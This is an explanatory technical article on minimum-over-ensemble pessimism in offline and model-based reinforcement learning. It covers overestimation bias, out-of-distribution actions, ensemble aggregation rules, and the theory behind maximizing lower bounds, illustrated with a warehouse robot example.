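# Minimum-over-ensemble pessimism in offline and model-based reinforcement learning

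## Background: how a learning agent exploits errors in its own estimates

Minimum-over-ensemble pessimism is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which actions earn reward. The agent trains several estimators of how good each action is and uses the lowest estimate, so an action looks good only if all the estimates are high. The method is meant to address a fault in ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent that looks for the highest estimate tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated.

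### States, actions and values

For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the *state* is the robot's current position, and an *action* is a move it can make from there. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each move, here 10 for getting a parcel to the loading dock and 0 for everything else. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a delivery reward delayed by three moves is worth 0.9³ × 10 now, or about 7.3.

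The *Q-function* of a policy gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The robot does not know this function and has to estimate it. It could finish each trip and add up the rewards, but most algorithms take a shortcut. The value of a move equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever the robot does next. So after a move from s to s′ that earned r, the algorithm trains its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the *Bellman target*:

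y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, a′ is the action with the highest estimate, so the target contains a maximum. *Actor-critic* algorithms instead use two networks. The *critic* is the learned Q-function, the *actor* is the policy, and training shifts the actor towards actions with higher critic values. This suits continuous controls such as a steering angle, where an algorithm cannot list and compare every action. In both designs the target contains an estimate, so the algorithm trains its estimates partly on other estimates.

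### Why noise turns into optimism

Suppose the robot stands at a junction with five aisles. All of them lead straight to the dock, so each is worth exactly 10. The robot estimates their values as 8, 11, 9, 12.5 and 9.5. It takes the maximum of these estimates and concludes that the junction is worth 12.5, even though the errors cancel out and the average estimate is 10.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a prime source of the failures that people kept running into when they combined Q-learning with neural networks. In symbols, if each estimate is the true value plus an error that averages zero, then

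E[max(Q + error)] ≥ max Q

Whatever the errors are, the maximum estimate is at least as large as the estimate for any given action. On average, it is therefore at least as large as that action's true value, and this holds for the best action too.

The size of the gap depends on the available actions. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that the maximum estimate over n equally good actions is too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average when the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and +ε. Five aisles with errors of up to 3 give an excess of 3 × 4/6 = 2, so the robot will on average value the junction at 12. Two aisles would give an excess of 1, and twenty would give about 2.7. If one aisle were worth 10 and the others 3, the error ranges would not overlap, so the robot would always pick the right aisle and the bias would vanish. The problem is worst where many actions are about equally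 good. This is common in navigation but less so in games, where a position often has only a few good moves.

Errors with a bell-shaped distribution have no maximum size, unlike evenly spread errors. For bell-shaped errors, *QSIM* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, derives an upper bound on the bias that grows slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of the number of actions.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that actor-critic algorithms have the same problem, even though they never compute the maximum explicitly. Updating the actor to increase the critic's estimates also makes it exploit their errors, and under mild assumptions the critic then overestimates the new policy's value. They measured this effect in DDPG, a widely used algorithm at the time, on two simulated walking tasks. The critic's estimates,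 averaged over 10,000 states, were clearly higher than the returns the policy actually earned over 1,000 episodes. Their remedy was to train two critics and use the smaller value, which is the simplest case of the minimum rule.

### How the error travels backwards

The inflated value at the junction does more harm because the Bellman target carries it back to the preceding state. With γ = 0.9, the target for the move that leads to the junction is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 on average, while the true value is 9. If the robot also has five equally good options at that earlier state, with the same amount of noise, the maximum adds another 2, and the next target carries the sum further back.

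| Moves before the junction | True value | Average estimate | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 11.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 12.2 | 4.9 |
| Very many | 0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |

The true values fall with distance from the dock, but the estimates rise. A robot that heads for higher values will therefore walk away from its goal, although no single estimate was initially off by more than 3. This is a worst case, because it assumes the full bias at every step. For this case, Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail once γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), where the goal reward is 1 and c is the bias added at each step. In the warehouse c is 0.2 in those units, so the limit is about 0.83 and a γ of 0.9 is too high. They also derived a condition for a milder case, in which the algorithm has learned every later value on the path correctly and only the first one is inflated. Even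 then, errors must stay below 0.0095 on a path of 60 steps with five actions per step.

Their experiment supported the analysis. A simulated robot with five possible moves had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for a collision. They tried six ways of representing the Q-function, and even the best stopped learning altogether at γ = 0.98. One of the weaker ones often produced values 10 or more above their targets, although no true value in this task can exceed 1.

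Underestimates do less damage. If the estimate for one aisle is too low, the maximum is taken from another aisle's value. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, split the error of Q-learning into its positive and negative parts and bounded each separately. The bound on the positive part can shrink more slowly than the bound on the negative part. This difference between upper bounds does not prove that positive errors shrink more slowly in every run, but Lee also constructed examples in which they do persist.

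An actor adds a further feedback loop. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the actor learns to choose a poor action if its estimated value is inflated, and that this choice then carries the inflated value into the next round of targets.

### Online and offline learning

In *online* learning, the agent keeps acting in its environment while it learns, so it can correct its overestimates. The robot tries the aisle with the estimate of 12.5, earns 10, and lowers the estimate. If another aisle now has the highest estimate, the robot tries that one next. Because the agent tends to try the actions it overestimates, it keeps collecting the data that corrects them. This correction is far from perfect, since the overestimation that Fujimoto and colleagues measured arose in agents that were interacting with their environment throughout.

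In *offline* learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It cannot act until training is over. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. A hospital has records of what doctors did and how patients fared, but it cannot let a half-trained policy treat patients.

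Now suppose the junction also has a ramp that no trip in the robot's logs used, because it ends at a locked gate. The critic is a neural network, so it still outputs a value for the ramp. If that value happens to be 14, the ramp has the highest estimate of any action there. The actor shifts towards it, and the Bellman target for every logged move into the junction now includes the 14. One trip up the ramp would expose the error if the robot were learning online, but the offline data contains no such trip, so further training spreads the error to the estimates for earlier moves.

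The ramp is an *out-of-distribution action*, one unlike those that the dataset contains for similar states. Levine and colleagues observe that such actions enter training through the targets. The algorithm evaluates the critic only at states from the dataset, but the actions in the target come from the current policy, which is trained to choose actions with high estimated values. So the critic's worst overestimates are the ones most likely to end up in the targets.

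Levine and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment in which Aviral Kumar and others trained a standard actor-critic algorithm offline on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The policy's actual return first improved and then fell sharply as training went on. Adding data did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the cause was not ordinary overfitting. *Coverage*, meaning how well the dataset represents the states and actions that a given policy would visit, seems to matter more than dataset size. If the logged actions are uniformly random, no action is out of distribution, and standard actor-critic algorithms can do very well without any safeguard.

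The agent could also avoid the problem by copying the logged behaviour, but then it would never improve on it. To do better, it has to act differently, and then it relies on estimates backed by less data. Pessimistic methods have to balance the possible improvement against the greater risk of error.

Much of the evidence on how well it does so comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that combines fixed training datasets, typically of about a million steps, with simulators for testing the finished policy. Scores are scaled so that an agent acting uniformly at random gets 0 and an expert gets 100. For the standard simulated locomotion tasks, the expert is an agent that learned online.

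### Wrong critics and wrong dynamics models

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and reward, and uses it to generate imagined experience. A *rollout* is a sequence of these imagined steps under some policy. The agent can exploit errors in the model as well as errors in its value estimates.

In the warehouse, a wrong critic assigns the ramp a value of 14 without predicting what would happen there. A wrong dynamics model predicts that the robot will drive up the ramp, pass through the locked gate and arrive at the dock. The agent can then compute the value of that imagined trip correctly and still get a wrong answer. Levine and colleagues describe how optimization makes this worse. Training selects for policies with high reward under the model, so it favours states and actions where the model's errors raise the predicted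 reward.

The two kinds of exploitation also differ in how far they can stray from the data. A critic trained on logged transitions evaluates unfamiliar actions only in logged states, while a model rollout can also reach unfamiliar states. Once the imagined robot is through the gate, the model has to predict what happens in a place it may have no data about, and its next prediction builds on that one.

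A bound that Levine and colleagues take from earlier work gives an idea of the scale. Let ε be the average error of the model's predictions, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and the true probability of any event. Even for a policy that sticks to the behaviour in the data, the bound allows the true return to fall below the model's estimate by as much as

2γ · r_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

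where r_max is the largest reward per step. Put in a small error of 0.01 and a maximum reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the possible shortfall is 1.8, out of a return that can't exceed 10. With γ = 0.99 it is 198, out of a return that can't exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. For policies that depart from the data, the bound adds further terms. Real models may do much better than this worst case, but long rollouts clearly give small errors room to grow.

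### Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

If the agent knew which estimates to distrust, it could discount them. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz suggested that estimators should be biased towards low predictions wherever data are sparse. But it is hard to tell where data are sparse, because a neural network's output for the ramp looks no different from its output for a well-travelled aisle.

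The agent needs a measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data and which more data would remove. Randomness in the environment remains however much data the agent has. If a forklift blocks an aisle on one trip in ten, the robot can learn the average delay in that aisle from enough logged trips, but it can't learn from them whether the forklift will be there today.

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an *ensemble* of several networks, called *members*, on the same task. In principle each member should get its own random resample of the dataset, but Levine and colleagues report that starting the networks from different random weights is enough in practice, and that resampling has generally brought little benefit. Training makes the members' estimates similar where there is plenty of data. Nothing constrains their estimates on the ramp, so they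 can differ widely, for example 14, 6, 9 and 3. The same idea works for dynamics models, whose members would make different predictions about where the ramp leads.

The agent can respond cautiously to this scatter by using a *lower confidence bound*, which is the average of the estimates minus some multiple of their standard deviation. Or it can use the *minimum rule* and value the ramp at its lowest estimate, 3, so any aisle with estimates around 10 looks better than the ramp.

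Levine and colleagues warn that this places high demands on the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. Reinforcement learning had long used such estimates for exploration, where an agent deliberately tries actions it is unsure about. For exploration, the set of plausible estimates only has to include some good behaviour, and including a lot of bad behaviour does little harm. An offline agent needs the uncertainty to reflect how reliable each value estimate is. If the ensemble's spread is too narrow on unfamiliar actions, the agent keeps exploiting errors, and if it is too wide, the agent avoids actions that are better than the ones it takes, a failure known as *over-pessimism*.

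## What taking the minimum of several estimates does

### A unanimous vote

The minimum rule kept the warehouse robot off the ramp because one member valued the ramp at 3. The other three estimates, 14, 9 and 6, made no difference. In general, the lowest of several numbers exceeds a threshold t exactly when all of them do:

min(Q₁, …, Q_N) > t if and only if Qᵢ > t for every i

The minimum exceeds a threshold only if every estimate does. The robot therefore leaves a route worth 10 for an unfamiliar one only if every member's estimate for the unfamiliar route is above 10. If the members' errors are independent and each member has probability q of estimating an action's value above the threshold, all N do so with probability q^N.

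Some methods estimate costs instead of rewards, so their cautious choice is the highest estimate. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains four cost critics and uses their largest estimate to decide whether an action is safe. This makes an action less likely to pass just because one critic underestimated its cost.

### How far the minimum falls below the average

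Suppose the members' estimates of an action are independent draws from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The expected minimum is then

E[min(Q₁, …, Q_N)] = m − c(N)σ

where c(N) depends only on the number of members. For two members it takes only a few lines to find. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. The gap between two such estimates is 2σ/√π on average, so the minimum lies σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, below m. For larger ensembles c(N) is an integral,

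c(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The integral has to be evaluated numerically, and John D. Cook gives a short program for it. A University of Washington table lists 0.564 for two draws and 1.539 for ten.

| Members | c(N) | Expected minimum if m = 10 and σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.9 |
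| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 3.9 |

Ensemble size therefore controls how pessimistic the estimate is. Adding members lowers the minimum but does not make it a more accurate estimate of m, whereas it would make an average more accurate. Each added member has less effect as the ensemble grows. Going from 10 members to 100 lowers the minimum by about as much as going from 2 to 10.

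The size of the reduction also depends on σ, so the rule can treat familiar and unfamiliar actions differently. An, Moon and colleagues (2021) checked this in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, using ten critics trained on a fixed dataset of mediocre HalfCheetah runs. They measured the penalty (the ensemble's average minus its minimum) for actions from the policy that collected the data and for random actions. The penalty was much larger for random actions throughout training, and it closely followed the standard deviation of the estimates. Adding critics widened the difference in penalty between the two sets of actions.

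But σ depends on how the critics are trained as well as on the dataset. In *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2022) compared the critics' disagreement about random actions with their disagreement about actions in the data, and found that the ratio grew faster with larger batches. With ordinary batches, the same number of critics reached a similar ratio only much later in training. Two ensembles of ten critics can therefore differ substantially in how pessimistic they are.

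The minimum also has to offset the overestimation caused by taking the maximum over actions. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) calculates the combined effect for an agent that takes the minimum over N members for each action and then picks the action with the highest minimum. Like Thrun and Schwartz, it assumes equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between two limits. For the junction with five aisles, each worth 10, and errors of up to 3 in either direction, the formula gives an average estimate of 12 with one member, 10.8 with two, almost exactly 10 with three, and 8.2 with ten. The ensemble size at which the two biases cancel depends on the number of actions, and with twenty aisles it would be five. Because the formula assumes the same amount of noise for every action, it doesn't determine how many members an agent needs when some actions are familiar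 and others are not.

### The same rule, for better and worse

Suppose a robot's usual route has a known value of 5, and each ensemble member's estimate of an unfamiliar route's value has a standard deviation of 2. The robot should take the unfamiliar route if its true value is 6, but not if it is 3. The robot switches when the lowest of the members' estimates is above 5.

For the bad route, 5 is one standard deviation above the true value, so a single estimate exceeds it with probability 0.16. For the good route, 5 is half a standard deviation below the true value, and a single estimate exceeds it with probability 0.69. The probability that all N members' estimates exceed 5 is the single-estimate probability raised to the power N.

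| Members | Robot takes the bad route (worth 3) | Robot takes the good route (worth 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.025 |

With ten ensemble members, the robot almost never takes the bad route, but it also misses the good one 39 times out of 40. Both results come from the same multiplication. Taking the minimum can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only a set of scattered estimates.

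Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which options the agent is likely to meet. The robot loses 2 by taking the bad route and 1 by missing the good one. If it meets one of each, its average total loss is 0.63 with one ensemble member, 0.57 with two and 0.98 with ten. Ten members are therefore hardly better than never trying anything unfamiliar, which would lose 1. If there are nine bad routes for every good one, the average total loss over ten choices is 3.2 with one member, 0.97 with two, 0.74 with three and 0.98 with ten. A higher proportion of bad options justifies more pessimism, but only slightly more in this example.

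An agent that compares many unfamiliar actions at once needs a larger ensemble to protect it from overestimates. If the robot faces twenty bad routes, the probability that at least one looks better than the usual route is 0.97 with one member, 0.40 with two, and about two in ten million with ten. An actor that searches a continuous range of actions for the highest value is closer to this case.

Better estimates would ease the conflict. On average, the minimum for a good action exceeds the value of the familiar one only if the good action's true advantage is larger than c(N)σ. The good route has an advantage of 1, so σ has to be below 1.8 with two ensemble members and below 0.65 with ten. If σ shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, reducing it from 2 to 0.65 takes about nine and a half times as much data on that route, which an online agent might collect but an offline agent can't.

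### One minimum per step or one for the whole plan

Each estimate discussed so far covers everything that follows an action. An agent that plans with several dynamics models can also take a separate minimum at each step, which can give a very different result.

Suppose an ensemble of two models evaluates a two-step plan. One model predicts a reward of 1 for the first step and 0 for the second, and the other predicts the reverse. Both predict a total reward of 1, so the minimum of the two totals is 1. But the minimum for each step is 0, so an agent that adds up the minimums at each step values the plan at 0. That would be the plan's value if neither step gave any reward, which neither model predicts.

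Adding up the minimum at each step is always at least as pessimistic as taking the minimum of the models' totals for the whole plan. The size of the difference depends on whether the same model is lowest throughout. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and each of ten models predicts the reward at each step with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1. If a model's errors at different steps are independent, they largely cancel out, and the error in its total has a standard deviation of 1. The minimum over whole plans is then about 1.5 below the true total on average, while the sum of the minimums at each step is about 15.4 below it. If instead each model is too high or too low by the same amount at every step, its errors don't cancel, and both methods give a result about 15.4 below the true total on average.

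The same distinction appears in robust optimization over models, where an agent plans for the worst model in some set. A set of models is *rectangular* if combining one model's predictions for some states with another's for the rest always gives a model in the set (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). The worst case can then be chosen separately in each state. The two-model ensemble above is not rectangular, and taking minimums step by step amounts to adding the missing combinations. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an earlier paper on non-rectangular sets, describes rectangular sets as "quite conservative" because they rule out any link between what happens in different states.

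Researchers accept rectangularity because it makes the computation manageable. With rectangular sets, an algorithm can work backwards from later states to earlier ones, much as it does with a single model. Without rectangularity, even finding a fixed policy's worst-case return can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A small ensemble avoids this difficulty because the agent can evaluate the policy in each model and take the lowest result. Finding the best policy is still hard. Grand-Clément shows that even with two possible models, the best policy may have to depend on more than the current state.

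Ensembles of critics raise the same choice. An and colleagues train all their critics towards one shared Bellman target:

y = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′))

(The full target also has a term that rewards the policy for varying its actions.) The target for one state uses the minimum estimate at the next state, and the estimates there were trained on targets that use the minimum at the state after that. The minimum therefore applies at every step, and the lowest estimate can come from different critics at different steps.

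*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism only at the starting state. For each policy, the method considers every Q-function that approximately satisfies the Bellman equation on the dataset. It scores the policy by the lowest starting value among these functions, then chooses the policy with the highest score. Because each function has to be consistent from one step to the next, the method can't combine a low value from one function with a low value from another. Xie and colleagues argue that this limits over-pessimism, which is harder to rule out with a penalty at every state and action. The exact method takes too much computation to use, so they also developed a practical version with slightly weaker guarantees.

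### How small penalties add up

When an agent applies pessimism at every step, each penalty carries over to all earlier states through the Bellman target. If each step lowers the estimate by p, the total reduction is

p + γp + γ²p + … = p/(1 − γ)

A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 1 when γ = 0.9 and 10 when γ = 0.99, so even a small penalty can determine what the agent does. Suppose a familiar way of working earns 0.50 per step and an unfamiliar one earns 0.55. With γ = 0.99, their true values are 50 and 55. If only the unfamiliar one carries the penalty, its estimate falls to 45 and the agent chooses the familiar one. The same penalty on every step of both would leave the ranking unchanged, so only the difference in penalties matters.

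Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024) derived this build-up for critics in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*. They showed that the gap between an action's true value and its pessimistic estimate follows the same kind of recursion as the value itself, with the penalty in place of the reward. Passing briefly through uncertain states therefore lowers the estimate by only the penalties for those few steps, while spending all the time in them lowers it by nearly the full p/(1 − γ).

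Their analysis also shows that a pessimistic critic converges to the true values only if the ensemble members come to agree completely or the algorithm reduces the pessimism to zero over time. In their experiments on standard simulated control tasks, the disagreement never fully disappeared. They also point out that if the ensemble's average is already too low, subtracting anything from it increases the error.

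Offline learning theory also uses penalties of this kind. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts an uncertainty term each time it computes a value from the values of later states. The resulting policy avoids regions the data covers poorly, even if their true value is high.

### Softer rules

The minimum is one of several ways to turn an ensemble's estimates into a single number. The table shows four of them applied to the ramp, first with the original estimates and then with the highest one raised from 14 to 30.

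| Rule | Estimates 14, 9, 6, 3 | Estimates 30, 9, 6, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Second-lowest estimate | 6 | 6 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 |

The mean is not pessimistic, and one extreme overestimate can raise it substantially. The same overestimate leaves the minimum unchanged but reduces the lower confidence bound (here the mean minus the spread), because the spread grows faster than the mean.

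With two members, the minimum equals a lower confidence bound set one standard deviation below the mean. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so subtracting it from their mean gives the smaller number, as Nauman and colleagues note. The factor of 0.56 for two members is consistent with this because it multiplies σ, the spread of the distribution that the estimates come from, and half the gap between two draws is on average only 0.56σ.

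In larger ensembles, the minimum and the lower confidence bound give different values. No member of an ensemble of N can be more than √(N − 1) standard deviations below the mean, so a lower confidence bound that subtracts this multiple of the standard deviation is never above the minimum. For ten members the multiple is 3, about twice what the minimum typically subtracts. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, replaces a minimum over several models with a lower confidence bound and uses this multiple to keep its theoretical guarantee. In practice, a multiple of 0.1, far smaller than the guarantee requires, worked better.

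A lower confidence bound lets the designer set the multiple directly, but the right setting varies between tasks. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) tried several multiples on D4RL datasets, with one training run for each. Raising the multiple from 0 to 1 reduced the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) has the agent learn the multiple during training and allows optimism as well as pessimism.

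Another option is a *low quantile*, such as the second- or third-lowest estimate. The third-lowest of ten estimates exceeds a threshold when at least eight of them do, while the minimum does so only when all ten do. In the example with the usual route worth 5, a robot using the third-lowest of ten would take the good route with probability 0.36, up from 0.025 with the minimum, and the bad one about once in 80,000 times. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, take a weighted average over the k models with the lowest predictions, with the most weight on the lowest. They proved that this value never falls as k increases, and that for a fixed k its average never rises as the ensemble grows.

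With these numbers, though, the plain mean does best. The mean of ten independent estimates has a standard deviation of 0.63, so the robot would take the good route with probability 0.94 and the bad one with probability 0.0008. If members erred independently around the truth, averaging them would usually be better than taking the minimum. The argument for pessimism depends on errors that the members share, which averaging can't remove.

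These rules all penalize disagreement among the members, which is different from aversion to chance outcomes. Suppose a forklift blocks the aisle on one trip in ten, and the reward is 0 for a blocked trip and 10 for any other. With enough data, every member estimates the aisle's value at about 9, so the minimum is also about 9. A risk-averse agent would still mark the aisle down because some trips yield no reward. The ramp is the opposite case, because its outcome is certain but the members disagree about it. The distinction is less clear when data are scarce, because chance then adds to the disagreement. If each of ten members had learned about the aisle from its own ten trips, their lowest estimate would be roughly 1.5 too low on average. With a thousand trips each, it would be about 0.15 too low.

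## The argument for maximizing a lower bound, premise by premise

The case for pessimism is based on a short proof, which applies to any method that scores each policy no higher than its true return, whether the score is an ensemble's minimum or something else.

### The proof

Let J(π) be the true expected return of a policy π, and let L(π) be an estimate of it. Suppose that L(π) never exceeds J(π) and never falls short of it by more than b(π). The agent picks the policy π̂ with the highest L. Then, for every policy π,

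J(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ J(π) − b(π)

The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound, the second because π̂ has the highest L, and the third because the gap for π is at most b(π). The chosen policy therefore earns at least as much as any other policy, minus that policy's gap. If the gap is small for one good policy, the chosen policy does well, even if the gaps for all the others are large.

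An agent that maximizes an unadjusted estimate gets a weaker guarantee. If each estimate is within e(π) of the truth, the same steps give

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − e(π) − e(π̂)

The last term is the error margin of the policy the agent chooses. Because that policy isn't known in advance, a guarantee has to allow for the largest margin of any policy.

| Policy | Estimate | Error margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
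| Usual route | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Longer aisle | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Ramp | 14 | 12 | 2 |

A robot that maximizes the lower bound takes the longer aisle, where it is sure to earn at least 11, rather than the ramp, which has the higher estimate but where it may earn only 2.

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) proves a general version of this asymmetry between errors. Underestimating a good option does little harm if the agent has another good option, but one large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad one. The paper's example is a choice among 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The best action gives 1 in 99% of cases, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Every other action gives 1 in only 1% of cases, and the data contain one trial of each. At least one of those 999 single trials almost certainly gave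 1, so that action has a perfect average. The best action's average is almost certainly below 1, so an agent that picks the highest average almost always picks a bad action. A standard statistical bound that holds for all 1,000 actions with 99% confidence subtracts about 0.02 from the best action's average and about 2.5 from each of the others, which leaves the best action with by far the highest value.

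Pessimism also has a price in the proof. Subtracting the full margin e(π) from each estimate produces a lower bound, but it can leave a gap of up to 2e(π), so the margin for the good policy counts twice. Buckman and colleagues also analysed an agent that subtracts only a fraction α of the margin. Its possible shortfall relative to π is

(1 + α) · e(π) + (1 − α) · (largest margin of any policy)

For the longer aisle, this value is 13 with no pessimism, 7.5 with α = 0.5, and 2 with α = 1. If all policies had the same margin, α would not affect which one is chosen. Buckman and colleagues call such a uniform penalty "blind pessimism" and point out that it achieves nothing, so the penalty has to be larger where the agent knows less.

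The proof is not in dispute, but its premises may not hold in a given case. L has to be a lower bound, and the data have to cover at least one good policy, or every good policy will have a large gap. The argument also assumes that the choice can't be corrected later and that a guarantee matters more than the average return.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turned the argument into an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. *Pessimistic value iteration* starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it does the following:

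1. For every state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state. After the last step, that value is 0.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a) that reflects how uncertain this estimate is.
3. It clips the result to the possible range, from 0 to the number of steps left.
4. In each state it selects the action with the highest result, and it uses that result as the state's value when it moves back one step.

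If the states and actions fit in a table, the penalty for taking an action in a state can be proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that action was taken in that state in the data. The version in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives an action with no data the same penalty as an action tried once.

The guarantee requires that, with high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step at once. The learned policy then falls short of the optimal policy by at most twice the total penalty that the optimal policy would incur along its own path. This bound doesn't depend on the amount of data on other paths. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n, the task has ten steps, and the data contain 400 examples of each step on the optimal path. The shortfall is then at most 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, out of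 a return of at most 10. If the data contain only one example of one of these steps, that step alone contributes 2, and the bound rises to 2.9.

Jin and colleagues attribute the failure of unadjusted maximization to what they call spurious correlation, which arises because the same data produce the errors and select the policy. For a policy fixed before seeing the data, unbiased errors would cancel out on average. They also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can improve on the guarantee in the worst case by more than factors that depend on the number of features, the number of steps and the logarithm of the amount of data. Buckman and colleagues extend the same reasoning to MOPO, an algorithm that penalizes uncertainty in a learned dynamics model.

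### Covering one good policy

How much data is enough depends on how closely the data match what a good policy would do. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure this with a coefficient C, the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of the share of time the policy would spend on a pair to that pair's share of the data. C equals 1 if the policy generated the data. If the policy spends 2% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 20. If the data lack a pair that the policy needs, C is infinite. In that case, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

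Many earlier guarantees required C to be finite for every policy, including terrible ones, but pessimism requires this only for the policy that the agent has to match. For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that an agent that maximizes a lower confidence bound loses at most about √(C/N) relative to any covered action, ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the number of data points. Choosing the action with the highest average reward has no such guarantee. They proved that for any dataset size of at least 500 points, there is a problem in which this rule loses nearly 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best action makes up more than 90% of the data on average.

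For longer tasks the numbers are much less comforting. With S states, the bound on the loss is roughly

√(S · C / ((1 − γ)⁵ · N))

For a problem with 1,000 states, C = 20 and γ = 0.99, which limits returns to 100, the formula requires about two trillion data points to guarantee a loss of at most 10, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Their lower limit for any algorithm, calculated in the same way, is about 200 million. A typical D4RL dataset has about a million. The theory gives a reason to expect pessimism to help, but it can't guarantee the performance of a policy trained on a dataset of that size.

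Pessimism is not always the best use of the data. In a single decision where the best action makes up more than half of the data, an agent can choose the most common action, and its expected loss shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of their penalty is optimal both in this case and when the best action is rarer.

### When a minimum is a lower bound

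The proof requires L(π) ≤ J(π), but taking the minimum over an ensemble does not ensure this. The minimum is at or below the true value only if at least one estimate is. If each member overestimates half the time, independently of the others, all N overestimate with probability 2^(−N), which is 25% for two members and about 0.1% for ten.

The 0.1% failure rate applies to a single policy chosen in advance, but the agent searches over many policies and takes the one with the highest minimum. With ten members and 1,000 policies whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one minimum is too high is 62%. Policies whose minimum is too high are also more likely to be selected. Reducing the probability to below 1% takes 17 members for 1,000 policies and 27 for a million. Each doubling of the number of policies requires one more member.

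That is a small drawback, and if some minimums exceed the true return by up to v, the guarantee weakens by at most v. But the calculation assumes that the members' errors are independent. If all members make the same mistake about the ramp, adding members doesn't help, and networks trained on the same data often share mistakes. Buckman and colleagues thought that using ensembles to compute the penalty had little theoretical justification. In their view, the only valid uncertainty bound for neural networks in 2020 was the trivial one, which assumes the largest possible error wherever the policy departs from the data.

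A larger ensemble is more likely to give a valid bound, but its minimum is also lower, which widens the gap b(π) and weakens the guarantee.

### Final choices and worst cases

If the agent can correct its mistakes, overestimating can do less harm than underestimating. Suppose the robot, whose usual route is worth 5, has ten unfamiliar routes, nine worth 3 and one worth 6. If one trip reveals a route's value, the robot loses 18 in total by trying all nine bad routes instead of taking its usual one. The good route gains 1 per trip, so 18 trips on it make up the loss, and the robot is ahead from then on. A robot that maximizes a lower bound may never try any of the unfamiliar routes, so it may never correct its underestimates. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is the bonus that online algorithms use to encourage exploration, with its sign reversed.

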